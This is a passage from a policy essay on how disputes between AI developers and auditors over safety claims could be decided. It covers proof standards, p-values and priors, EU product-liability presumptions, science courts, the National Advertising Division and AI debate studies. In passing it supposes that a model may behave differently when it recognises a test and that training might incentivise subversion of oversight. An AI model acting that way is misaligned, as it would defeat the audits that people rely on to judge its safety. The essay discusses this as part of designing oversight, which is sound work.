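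In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) defends this way of thinking about proof, arguing that judges should minimise the expected costs of their decisions. In *Burden of Proof*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares the choice to medical treatment, where a doctor weighs the benefit to patients who are ill against the side effects for those who aren't. Others hold that a high probability isn't enough. According to the encyclopedia, Dale Nance thinks the evidence must also be reasonably complete, meaning that it includes what a conscientious investigation would have found. This matters for AI, where a model may look unlikely to be dangerous only because nobody has tested it properly.

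The parties will also disagree about *D* and *H*. A developer would include the benefits its users lose, and an auditor would include deaths the developer considers far-fetched. The formula uses only the ratio of the two, which makes agreement easier, but someone should set that ratio before the results arrive.

The size of *D* depends on whether blocking a release means banning it or delaying it. Suppose a permanent ban on a safe model would cost $2 billion, a three-month delay would cost $50 million, and releasing the model if it is dangerous would cause $1 billion of harm. The threshold is then about 67% for a ban but just under 5% for a delay, assuming that three months of further testing would actually find the danger. A developer's strongest arguments about lost benefits usually apply to a ban, but an auditor is often asking only for more time.

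The standard also has to apply to the whole conclusion. Suppose a safety claim relies on the three assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart listed for tests of an existing model, and each is 98% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is false is about 6%. A false assumption doesn't make the model dangerous, but it removes support for the claim, and a decision-maker who checked each assumption separately could easily miss the combined chance of error.

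### Why a p-value is not the probability of danger

The 0.26 and 0.92 in the earlier example are p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The cost formula instead requires the probability that the model is dangerous given the result. A p-value of 0.92 does not mean that Model K has a 92% chance of breaking the 1% limit.

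To get from the test result to the probability of danger, the decision-maker also needs the probability of danger before the test, known as the prior. Suppose, as a simplification, that Model K is either a safe model with a failure rate of 0.1% or a dangerous one with a rate of 1%. The safe model would get through 299 runs without a failure about 74% of the time, and the dangerous one about 5% of the time. A clean result is therefore about fifteen times as likely from the safe model. This figure is called a likelihood ratio, and it changes the odds as follows:

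| Chance of danger before the test | Chance after 299 clean runs | Decision at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | Release |
| 50% | 6% | Block |
| 80% | 21% | Block |

The test passes the 5% convention in every row, but only the first row satisfies the 5% threshold for danger.

There is no settled way to choose the prior. Giving each possibility an equal chance makes the prior depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. The presumption of innocence suggests a very low prior for guilt but doesn't specify a number, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. For AI, the records of similar earlier models would be a better guide where they exist. The experts could also report only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the decision-maker. This would be compatible with much of existing law. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) shows that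 many legal rules, including prohibitions, can be written as likelihood ratio tests.

Courts don't treat the 5% significance level scientists use as a legal standard. *Error Costs, Legal Standards of Proof and Statistical Significance* (Kobayashi, Gelbach and Burtis, 2017) cites *Matrixx v. Siracusano*, in which the US Supreme Court unanimously refused to make statistical significance the test of whether information was material to investors. *Legal Sufficiency of Statistical Evidence* argues that under the ordinary civil standard, a normally distributed estimate is sufficient evidence if its p-value is below 0.5.

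Two failures in 100 runs are too few for the normal distribution to fit well, but applying the rule here shows how much the outcome depends on the standard of proof. The auditor's 0.26 would now be enough to win. A developer with the burden of proof would need only 69 clean runs, compared with 299 under the 5% test. An audit contract is therefore incomplete if it says who must prove a claim but not how convincingly.

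### Should developers have to prove safety?

The most common argument for putting the burden on developers is that they have the information. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, took roughly this position in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), which holds AI companies responsible for proving that their systems work as claimed. It quotes a proposal by three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, that "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful". The groups contrasted this with relying on companies' goodwill, audits after release, or underfunded agencies and injured users.

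Developers also control the risk. They decide how to train a model, who uses it internally and when to release it, so they can often fix a problem that an auditor could only report. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes a particularly strict rule, under which a developer that keeps its methods closed would have to show that its model did not cause a reported harm. A developer that registered its training and inference practices with a public authority would instead have them assessed against a recognised standard. The paper concedes that this choice would slow development. The rule could also be unfair, because if a scammer might have used any of ten models, nine innocent developers would each have to prove that their model wasn't involved. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but the paper notes that this requirement creates no new liability for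 harm caused by AI.

The strongest reason to place the burden of proof on the developer is that some harm is irreversible, and compensation is no use after a large enough catastrophe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators might eventually approve some frontier training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A run would not go ahead unless regulators were assured that its risks were low enough, so inconclusive evidence would count against the developer.

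The main objection to making developers prove safety is that nobody can prove that a danger is absent. Some critics regard such a duty as a ban on AI development in practice, because nobody yet knows what the proof would look like. This objection is too strong for claims about ordinary failure rates. Even proof beyond reasonable doubt doesn't require absolute certainty in law, and 299 clean runs are good evidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time. But a limit of one in a billion would require about three billion clean runs, so the objection holds for testing against the worst harms. The developer would have to rely on other evidence, such as limits on what the model can access, and the decision-maker would have to judge arguments that can't be reduced to a failure count.

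Critics also object on grounds of delay and competition. In comments that NTIA quotes, the International Center for Law & Economics warned that licensing could slow even the correction of errors in products already in use. Engine, arguing on behalf of startups, predicted a "regulatory moat" around large companies. OpenAI, by contrast, supported licences for future models more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". But a large developer can afford a duty like this far more easily than a startup can, so OpenAI's support doesn't resolve Engine's concern. Applying the duty only to frontier models would resolve much of that concern, because few startups train them.

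Some supporters of strict safety rules worry instead that a heavy burden would hold back careful developers while a less careful rival deployed first. This concern is most convincing when the burden comes from a voluntary contract, since a reckless developer can refuse to sign. A law covering every developer that sells in a large market would help, though it wouldn't reach a company that stayed out of that market.

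A developer should carry the burden of proof when the possible harm is severe and the developer holds the evidence. The case for this is much weaker when the harm is small or reversible.

### Article 10 and the shared burden

A middle course requires the auditor to show a specific and credible reason to doubt the claim before the developer has to answer it. Article 10 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive contains a detailed version of this approach. The directive's disclosure rule also requires an injured person to make a plausible claim before getting the manufacturer's evidence. The directive is about the closest model in European law, because the EU has no general liability regime for AI. The Commission formally withdrew its proposal for one on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*).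 Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

Article 10 starts with the ordinary rule. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. But a court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it has to disclose, and also in these two cases:

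- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. The Directive's preamble includes products without the logging that the law requires.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. The shutdown of the resident's AI heating controller on a January night might count as an obvious malfunction, and illness from cold is typical of a heating failure. The manufacturer could still rebut either presumption, perhaps with a log showing that someone had switched the heating off by hand.

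Under Article 10(4), a court must presume the defect or its causal link to the damage if the case's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that it is likely. According to the preamble, the claimant should give arguments for the difficulty but needn't prove it or explain how the AI system works. The defendant can contest all of this, including the difficulty.

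In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), European Commission researchers Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues had already described why disclosure might not be enough. They worked through cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education, and concluded that an expert could struggle to prove a fault or defect even if the defendant cooperated and supplied its documentation, training data and logs. A machine-learning system finds statistical patterns without necessarily learning what causes what, so it can fail unpredictably when, for example, the lighting changes. An expert may not be able to tell why from its internal calculations.

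In practice, these presumptions can come close to reversing the burden of proof, since a manufacturer that can't rebut one loses, although the preamble describes them as a way to help claimants without a reversal. How much Article 10(4) helps will also vary by country. According to the preamble, national law often requires a high degree of probability, and where it does, having to show only that something is "likely" makes a claimant's task meaningfully easier. In Ireland, where the civil standard is already the balance of probabilities, Article 10(4) may change very little.

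Article 11 places some burdens of proof on the manufacturer from the start. For example, a manufacturer whose defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, has to prove it. The court judges this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. An audit contract could adopt the same rule for developers that claim a failure was unforeseeable.

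Other parts of Article 10 would need more changes to suit an audit. The Directive compensates people after an injury, while an auditor hopes to prevent one. If *H* is nineteen times *D*, a 6% chance of danger is enough to justify delaying a model. An auditor that had to show danger was "likely" before the developer had to respond would lose most of the cases in which a delay was justified. A concrete reason to doubt the developer's evidence should therefore be enough to require a response.

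The contract must also state which burden shifts to the developer. If only the burden of production shifts, the developer can respond with some decent evidence, and the auditor still has to persuade the decision-maker. If the burden of persuasion shifts, the developer loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. For severe harms, the contract should shift the burden of persuasion, because otherwise the developer could answer a serious doubt with a weak test and win if the evidence is evenly balanced.

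In the Model K example, two security holes in 100 programs would be a reasonable initial showing, even though they didn't prove the auditor's case at the 5% level. The developer might answer with 299 new programs and no holes. Taken alone, those runs would pass, but the two sets together contain 2 failures in 399 runs, and a model at the 1% limit would do at least that well about 24% of the time. Unless the developer has changed the model, the old failures should count, because otherwise any developer could erase a bad result by starting again. The developer would then need 528 clean runs on top of the original 100. If it has changed the model, its claim is about a new version and it should submit new evidence.

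One serious weakness of the middle course is that an auditor can't raise a specific doubt about a danger that nobody has investigated. The contract should therefore accept a contention of omission, such as a complaint that the developer never tested for a particular harm, as the initial showing.

### Claims about what a model can't do

These tests work best for a safety claim about how often something goes wrong in a stated setting. A capability claim, such as "the model cannot write a working attack on a power station's control system", is harder to test. Suppose an auditor asks for such an attack 299 times and gets nothing usable. If the requests are a random sample of ordinary use, the result is good evidence that ordinary users would succeed less than 1% of the time. It is much weaker evidence about an expert with better prompts, extra tools or the ability to train the model further,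 and no random sample can include methods that haven't been invented yet.

A single genuine success in eliciting a capability proves that the model has it, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the capability is absent. It makes sense to require an auditor that alleges a capability to demonstrate it when that is safe, but the developer shouldn't be allowed to treat a failed demonstration as proof that the model lacks the capability.

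A model can also have a dangerous capability and still be safe in a particular setting because of monitoring, restricted access or human approval. The developer must then prove that these protections work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the protections may not carry over to the model's next user, since a customer acquires the AI without the developer's oversight environment. It recommends that developers supply explicit conditions of use with their models, as makers of safety-critical components do for cars and railways. If a customer removed the human approver, the developer's safety claim would no longer apply, even if every test result supporting it was accurate.

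A real inability claim, with no assumptions about oversight, would be more useful to that customer, but the developer would have to support it with a record of how hard people tried to disprove it. For instance, the developer could report that five security experts spent three weeks trying to get a working attack from the model, using their own tools and further training, and failed. An auditor could then name a promising method the experts hadn't tried, and the developer would have to test it or withdraw the broader claim that the model can't produce a working attack.

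## Choosing who decides and how adversarial the process should be

Suppose the developer spends two days on the method the auditor named, gets no working attack from the model, and considers its claim proved. The auditor thinks two days was far too short. Somebody else has to decide between them, preferably not a committee of one side's board like the one in OpenAI's contract with Transluce.

### Five possible decision-makers

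The parties could give the decision to a court, an arbitrator (a private judge they appoint), an expert whose finding binds them by contract, a standing panel of technical specialists, or a private body licensed by the government. The table is a rough comparison.

| Decision-maker | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Usually a generalist who relies on experts | High, since neither side picks or pays the judge | Often years | Can compel evidence and punish disobedience |
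| Arbitrator | The parties can pick a specialist | Fairly high, though the parties pay | Months or longer | Courts in most countries enforce the award |
| Binding expert | Very high on one narrow question | Depends on who appoints the expert | Weeks | The winner may have to sue for breach of contract |
| Standing panel | High, and grows with each case | High if neither side controls its funding | Weeks | Only what a contract or law gives it |
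| Licensed private body | High if it pays well | Doubtful if developers choose and pay it | Weeks or months | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate |

Developers and auditors can already use courts, arbitrators or experts whose decisions are binding. A standing panel for AI safety disputes would be new, as would a licensed body with power to settle them, although California now has a law on standards for independent verification organizations.

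A court has the strongest powers, but it can only decide legal claims. The complaint that a developer's safety case is weak is a legal claim only if a contract or statute makes it one.

A binding expert can investigate personally, whereas an arbitrator generally decides on what the parties present. Accountants often act as binding experts when the buyer and seller of a company disagree about the final price. English courts usually hold the parties to the expert's decision, even if it's wrong, as long as the expert acted honestly and answered the question the parties asked. This process would work well for deciding whether a log came from checkpoint 3.1, but it would be rash to use it to decide whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

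Construction offers a model for a standing panel. Large projects often appoint a dispute board at the start, so that its members know the site before a dispute arises. British law also lets a party to most construction contracts take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The parties must comply straight away, though a court or arbitrator can reach a different result later. An AI panel could combine both practices by learning the developer's systems in advance and making quick decisions that hold until someone reviews them.

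Licensing has a different weakness. If developers can choose among several licensed bodies, strict bodies may lose customers to laxer ones. The government can revoke a lax body's licence but may not notice the problem until after an accident.

A party with a weak case can also have reason to avoid an expert decision-maker. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) quotes advice that the owner of a doubtful patent should avoid an expert arbitrator, who "will know exactly how weak the patent is", and go before an inexperienced judge instead. A developer with a weak safety case has the same incentive. The audit contract should therefore name the decision-maker before either side knows how strong its case will be.

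### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", which journalists later called the science court. He was concerned with what he called mixed decisions, in which a government has to act on unsettled science and also make a political or moral choice. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), Kantrowitz distrusted the usual advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. He wanted to separate scientific questions from political ones and judges from advocates, and to publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination to the proposal.

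Mazur, a sociologist who had independently proposed something similar, illustrated this division with nuclear power. Scientist-judges could decide whether a certain dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but they had no special wisdom about how many cancers a society should accept in exchange for electricity. Similarly, a panel could find that Model K exceeds its permissions in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and leave others to decide whether that's tolerable.

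A task force under President Ford, with Kantrowitz as chair and Mazur as a member, worked out a procedure in 1976:

1. Interested groups propose cases, and the court selects the advocates much as an agency selects contractors.
2. Each side lists the facts it relies on, and the court records those that both accept.
3. The advocates argue over the remaining facts and cross-examine each other before the judges.
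4. The court publishes the agreed statements, its findings on the disputed ones, and the questions that nobody can yet answer.

About 250 people attended a meeting on the plan in September 1976. By January 1977 the leaders of the major American scientific societies had endorsed a trial run, but Jimmy Carter became president that month and the new administration had other priorities.

#### The attempts

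The best chance of a real test came in Minnesota, where the governor suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line. A mediator spent months trying to get the utilities and their opponents to agree to one, but the attempt had failed by the spring of 1978. Kantrowitz, who invented the science court, claimed two successes elsewhere. He said the threat of one had brought experts together over routine breast x-rays for women under 50, after which professional societies changed their advice. He also said a federal energy agency had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors. But Jurs found that nobody ever ran the full-scale federal test.

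Mazur ran part of the procedure on the question of whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines are a health hazard. Scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings during a three-year controversy but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who believed the fields were hazardous, gave Mazur a list of factual claims. Their opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable, so Becker and Marino revised the list, and the opponents generally found the new version much better. Mazur stopped before any judging because he was satisfied that the factual disputes could be isolated.

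Kantrowitz also held hearings at universities, on leaked chemicals at Love Canal and on the "Star Wars" missile defence plan. These were more like college seminars than trials. In all these exercises, Mazur reports, the experts disagreed about less than they had expected, and nobody could resolve the few remaining disputes with the existing data. Surprisingly for a founder of the science court, he concluded that it didn't need judges. He thought it would be enough for a referee to help the two sides write one list of agreed facts and another of disputed facts.

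That conclusion doesn't carry over to AI very well. Data on the health effects of power lines can take decades to collect, while an agreed re-test of a model may take days. Somebody also has to decide whether the re-test was good enough and whether the developer may deploy the model in the meantime. But Mazur's lists take little effort to produce and would make a sensible first stage, since the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent much of their effort working out what the claims meant.

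#### The objections

Critics raised several objections, and some of them apply to an AI panel too.

The most common objection to the science court was that nobody can separate facts from values. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing the significant questions already involves political judgment. Mazur calls this objection a red herring because the problem never caused serious trouble in his trials. Kantrowitz went further, writing that "when the acceptance of facts is determined by anybody's values, we depart from science."

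Neither reply refutes Casper's narrower point that once the parties have written down a question about Model K's failure rate, a panel can answer it without deciding how much risk is acceptable. But a developer could still choose only questions about harms that are easy to test, so the auditor needs an equal right to add questions.

Another critic, Richard Talbott, pointed out that anyone competent to judge a technical dispute has probably already formed firm views on it. Kantrowitz's solution was to use scientists from neighbouring fields as judges. For AI, a panel might include a statistician, a computer security specialist and someone who has investigated aircraft accidents, with at most one member from frontier AI research. They would need longer to understand the model, but few would have worked for the developer or hope to work there.

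Others feared an official version of scientific truth that would silence dissent and cut off funding for minority views. The task force wrote in its 1976 interim report, quoted by Field in *Science Courts*, that it had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth". It wanted a defensible basis for urgent decisions. A panel could reduce the danger of an official truth by publishing dissents and limiting each finding to a specific version of the model.

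Lack of consent stopped the science court in Minnesota. In every exercise Mazur describes, the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part and the winning side had to be prodded. In AI disputes, the developer is usually the winning side because it can keep using or selling its model while the argument continues. A developer is therefore much more likely to agree to a panel before a dispute than during one, unless refusing would put it at a disadvantage.

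### The National Advertising Division

American advertisers created the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971, when they were facing calls for government regulation. NAD, part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, decides whether national advertising is truthful. Participation is voluntary, but if an advertiser refuses to take part or ignores the result, NAD refers the matter to a government agency, usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and issues a press release.

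*The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (BBB National Programs, 2025) allows almost anyone to bring a challenge. The main exception is a law firm acting for a client it won't name. NAD can also open cases itself. The challenger identifies the claims it objects to, and the advertiser then has to substantiate them. BBB National Programs' *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the burden of proof is on the advertiser.

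A case can follow one of three tracks:

| | Fast track | Standard | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for | One clear issue with simple evidence | Most disputes | Several expert reports, technical evidence or many products |
| Length of each submission | 5 pages | 20 pages | 30 pages |
| Advertiser's first response | 10 business days | 15 business days | 15 business days unless rescheduled |
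| Decision | 20 business days after NAD sends out the challenge | 20 business days after the last submission or meeting | 30 business days after the last submission or meeting |
| Fee for a company with revenue under $250 million | $15,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |

Companies that support BBB National Programs as "National Partners" pay a lower fee, and larger companies pay up to $79,000. NAD can waive the fee for hardship. On the standard track, the challenger has 10 business days to reply to the advertiser, who then has 10 more for a final response. If every step, including meetings and the decision, takes the full time allowed, the case lasts 70 business days, or about 14 weeks. In practice, ordinary cases can take four to six months.

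The rules favour the advertiser. An advertiser can show NAD its trade secrets and give the challenger only a summary of the methods and results, while NAD must ignore any data that a challenger withholds from the advertiser. An advertiser can also appeal as of right, whereas a challenger must first show a substantial likelihood of a different result and can't appeal on the fast track.

Appeals go to the National Advertising Review Board, which usually hears them in a panel of five, with three members from advertisers, one from an advertising agency and one from the public. Nobody whose employer sells a product that competes with the advertiser's may serve. BBB National Programs (2026) announced a pool of 93 people for this year's panels. The panel hears new arguments but no new evidence, and it doesn't have to defer to NAD.

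#### Results

NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). It found the advertising fully substantiated in only six. In 58 the advertiser had to modify or drop the challenged claims, and in 28 the outcome was mixed. Most of the rest were administrative closings or checks on compliance with earlier decisions. The appeal panels heard eight cases and upheld NAD in all of them.

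These figures don't show that NAD is biased against advertisers. A competitor is unlikely to spend $10,000 or more challenging a claim it expects the advertiser to prove. Advertisers also sometimes drop a claim without waiting for a ruling.

NAD referred 12 of the 143 cases to government. Perkins Coie's *National Advertising Division Launches Fast-Track Swift Process* gives a compliance rate of 95%, but this is NAD's own figure and dates from about 2020. Perkins Coie also says the FTC reports examining every referral. Companies probably cooperate with a body that can't fine them in large part because the FTC might investigate if they don't. Davis+Gilbert's *Inside NAD 2025* (2025) still described the FTC as an important backstop. An AI panel with no regulator to refer cases to would have much less influence over a developer that wanted to ignore it.

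Competitors brought 106 of the 143 cases. Public interest groups brought three, and consumers brought none. A right to complain evidently isn't enough, because a challenger also needs money, knowledge and a motive. Rival AI developers have all three, and an audit procedure could let them challenge each other's safety claims. They could spot a misleading test much faster than most outsiders. But a rival might use a challenge to delay a competitor's release, and no rival would want to attack a weakness that its own models share.

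#### AI claims before NAD

NAD already hears disputes about AI products, including 2025 cases about Apple Intelligence and Microsoft 365 Copilot. In one AI case, it recommended changing a productivity claim because the supporting study had measured only whether people felt more productive. NAD also objected to a Google video that made Gemini appear to do things it couldn't do in the way shown, according to Advertising Week. Google removed the video from search results. In a case about a bassinet that supposedly translates babies' cries, NAD looked for evidence about the model's training data as well as its testing, according to *NAD Decision Provides Guidance on Substantiating AI Claims* (2026).

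NAD expects a company to have its evidence when it makes a claim. An audit procedure should adopt this rule. A developer that announced in March that its model was safe couldn't defend that claim with tests it ran in June, although the new tests might support a new claim.

NAD's process would suit safety disputes less well in other ways. NAD can decline a case that is too technical for it to analyse meaningfully, as many disputes about frontier models would be. It also reviews only advertising, which probably excludes a safety case written for an auditor.

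The biggest difference is that withdrawing a claim doesn't settle a dispute about an AI model the way it can settle one about an advertisement. Kami Vision advertised that its camera could detect falls with 99.5% accuracy. After NAD opened an inquiry, the company dropped the claim and stopped marketing the system, so NAD never analysed the figure (Mondaq's *NAD Continues to Scrutinize AI Claims*). That's a good result for advertising, since nobody will read the claim again. But a developer that withdrew the claim "this model doesn't exceed its permissions" would still have the model, so an AI panel needs the power to continue the inquiry for as long as the developer uses the model.

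### When rivals reveal the truth

NAD's cases come mainly from companies that want to beat their competitors, and economists have studied when such self-interest helps a decision-maker.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) begins with a single party that can stay silent but can't lie. Suppose a developer knows that its model's failure rate is 0.1%, 0.5% or 2%, and can prove the true figure. A sceptical decision-maker treats silence as an admission of 2%, so a developer with a lower rate does better by disclosing it. Only a developer with a rate of 2% would stay silent, so the decision-maker learns the true rate without hearing from an opponent.

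This works only if the decision-maker knows what the developer wants and what it could have proved. A less sophisticated decision-maker might believe whatever it hears. Milgrom and Roberts show that competition can protect even this decision-maker, provided that whenever it is about to make the wrong decision, some party knows the missing facts, can prove them and prefers the right decision. That party will then reveal the facts.

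In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask who will search for the evidence. A simplified version of their model shows why two biased searchers may be better than one neutral searcher. Suppose the default is to delay an AI model's release for three months. Finding only evidence of safety would justify releasing it now, and finding only evidence of danger would justify a ban. If both kinds turn up, or neither does, the delay stands. A search for either kind has a 60% chance of success.

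A neutral investigator gets a bonus only for changing the default, because a bonus for keeping it would reward doing nothing. An investigator who searches one side earns the bonus 60% of the time. One who searches both sides earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. The second search doubles the work and lowers the chance of payment, so no bonus of this kind can make it worthwhile. An investigator who found both kinds of evidence would also be tempted to hide one to get the bonus.

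With two advocates, each gets a bonus if its side wins. If the opponent is searching, an advocate wins 24% of the time by searching and never wins otherwise. A large enough bonus therefore keeps both searching. However, the advantage of using two advocates depends on paying for outcomes. If an employer can check how thoroughly an investigator searched, an ordinary salary might work just as well.

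Gordon Tullock was much less impressed by advocates. In *Trials on Trial* (1980), he argued that adversarial procedure wastes money because much of the spending comes from the side that is trying to mislead the court. In the simplest version of the contest model named after him, the merits have no effect, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If both sides value victory at *V*, each spends *V*/4. The two sides would spend a total of $100 million on a dispute worth $200 million to each.

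Developers and auditors rarely have equal stakes. If winning is worth *V*₁ to the developer and *V*₂ to the auditor, the developer's chance of winning in this model is *V*₁/(*V*₁ + *V*₂). Suppose winning is worth $200 million to the developer and $2 million to the auditor. The developer then wins 99% of the time, and the two sides together spend only about $2 million. Very little is wasted, but the result provides almost no evidence about the AI system's safety. This is a worst case, because real decision-makers respond to the merits, but it's a good argument for page limits and for paying some of the auditor's costs.

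Several assumptions behind the case for rival parties fail when one side controls the model:

- *Both sides know the facts.* The auditor may not know that a damaging log exists, so it can't ask for the log or draw attention to its absence.
- *Evidence can be hidden but not faked.* The auditor often has to trust the developer about which checkpoint produced a result, and the model itself may behave differently when it recognises a test.
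- *Both sides can search.* The auditor may depend on the developer for computing power, model access and permission to talk to staff.
- *Someone always prefers the right decision.* An auditor that hopes for more access next year may prefer to let a doubtful claim pass.

Disclosure rules can give an auditor the logs, but they can't give it a reason to use them.

### Experiments with people

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker ran experiments comparing adversarial and inquisitorial procedure. In one, published with Allan Lind in 1973, students played lawyers who could buy facts about a case before presenting it. Some represented one party, while others investigated for the court. The partisan lawyers searched harder than the court's investigators when the early facts went against their client.

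That diligence is useful, but it can mislead a judge. Suppose there are 40 relevant facts, 30 of which suggest that a model is dangerous. A hard-working advocate for the developer might find all 10 reassuring facts, while the auditor stops after finding 10 worrying ones. The judge hears 10 facts on each side and thinks the case is close. In the experiment, the adversarial version similarly made the weaker side's case look stronger than the full set of facts justified.

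A 1972 experiment gave a better reason to use opposing advocates. The researchers first showed some participants similar cases that led them to expect a particular verdict, then presented the evidence. These expectations influenced the participants' verdicts less when two opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one neutral person did. Thibaut and Walker also found that people, including many who lost, generally considered adversarial procedure fairer.

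But they didn't recommend it for every dispute. In a 1978 article, they argued that the decision-maker should control the process in disputes about truth, while the parties should control it in disputes about fairness. In a passage Jurs quotes, they wanted scientific questions to go to a scientist or panel of scientists "fully capable of evaluating the particular claims in dispute".

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) tested a question closer to the one about auditors. Participants acted out a legal dispute in which one side had reason to hide an important fact. The experimenters varied whether the parties controlled the questioning (adversarial) or the decision-maker did (inquisitorial), and whether the other side had any clue to the hidden fact. The inquisitorial procedure was better at revealing the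 fact when only one side knew about it, but the adversarial procedure was better when the other side had a clue.

These were short exercises with simple facts, and no participant had a billion-dollar product at stake. But the pattern in the Block experiment makes sense, because an opponent with a clue knows what to ask and has a strong reason to keep asking. Without one, an opponent can only guess. An auditor that has read Model K's trial logs has plenty of clues. An outside group working from a blog post and a table of scores has hardly any, and would do better with a neutral investigator who could go in and look.

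### Debate between AI systems

AI researchers have studied opposing advocates because people may soon have to judge answers from models that know far more than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one.

Early tests used questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used human debaters. Judges who heard a debate chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% for judges who heard a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). With debate, human judges were right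 88% of the time, up from 60% without help, and AI judges were right 76% of the time, up from 48%.

Debate's results were less impressive on other kinds of questions. Kenton and colleagues (2024) included mathematics, coding and logic tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat a single consultant assigned to argue a random side on every type of task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when they didn't.

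None of this shows that debate is better than a neutral investigation, because a consultant who argues for a wrong answer half the time is more like an unopposed lawyer than an honest investigator. Both debaters could also read the same story, and the judge could often check that a quotation was real. Auditors and developers seldom have such equal access to the evidence. The AI debaters were also models from 2024 or earlier, and current models may be considerably more persuasive, which could either help or mislead the judge.

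American evidence law could supply some rules for these debates, since courts have long handled high-stakes disputes before fallible judges. A federal court generally admits relevant evidence unless a rule excludes it. Some rules exclude evidence, such as a person's past character or a remark made outside court, because people tend to give it too much weight. A judge can also exclude evidence if the risk of misleading the jury, confusing it or wasting time substantially outweighs the evidence's value. Developers could train AI debaters to avoid arguments that raise the same problems, or a mediator could remove those arguments before the judge sees them.

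The analogy is limited because these rules developed largely for juries, and an expert panel needs less protection. An argument from character may even be relevant in an audit, where a developer's record of incomplete disclosure is a good reason to check its logs. Screening also gives the mediator a lot of power. The rule against wasting time would be the most useful to copy, since an AI debater can produce a thousand pages of plausible objections in an afternoon.

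For now, AI debate would be most useful for helping the panel with research. Two AI systems could read the same 3,000 transcripts, one looking for violations and the other for innocent explanations, and each would have to link every point to a specific passage. The panel would then read those passages and decide for itself. Neither system should come from the developer whose model is under review.

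### Matching the process to the question

Opposing parties are most useful when both have seen the evidence and disagree about what it means. They might dispute whether nine similar tests count as nine pieces of evidence, whether practice hacking contests predict real attacks, or whether a safety case has left out a serious harm. An auditor has the knowledge and motive to attack the developer's reasoning, and the developer can expose the auditor's exaggerations. The panel needs enough expertise to follow the argument, but it doesn't have to think of every objection itself.

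A neutral investigator is better for facts that only the developer can see, such as which checkpoint it tested, whether it deleted any transcripts, how long a monitor was off and what engineers wrote to each other about a failed test. Questioning by an uninformed opponent is a poor way to uncover these facts. The investigator should have direct access to the systems and staff, and should take requests from both sides about where to look. The investigator can also examine secrets that the auditor isn't allowed to read, because nobody else can challenge them.

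Some disputes, such as one over OpenAI's claim that training did not incentivise subversion, contain both kinds of question. An investigator should first establish what the training rewarded, and the parties should then argue about whether those rewards amounted to an incentive for subversion. If the parties argue first, they will mostly argue about what might be in the records.

Neither process can settle how much risk is acceptable. A panel of engineers has no better claim than anyone else who might be harmed to choose between one failure in 1,000 tasks and one in 10,000. For serious public dangers, a legislature or regulator should set the limit. Until one does, the developer and auditor can write a limit into their contract, but people outside the contract haven't agreed to it.

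## Proceedings between regulators and developers

The European Union has already written some of these limits into law. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine those that breach them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

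The Commission doesn't seem to have opened a case under the Regulation by early December, so nobody knows yet how well it works. The AI Act also applies mainly to models that a company puts on the EU market. Model K has been an internal tool until now, so suppose its developer starts selling it to European software companies.

### Who can start a case

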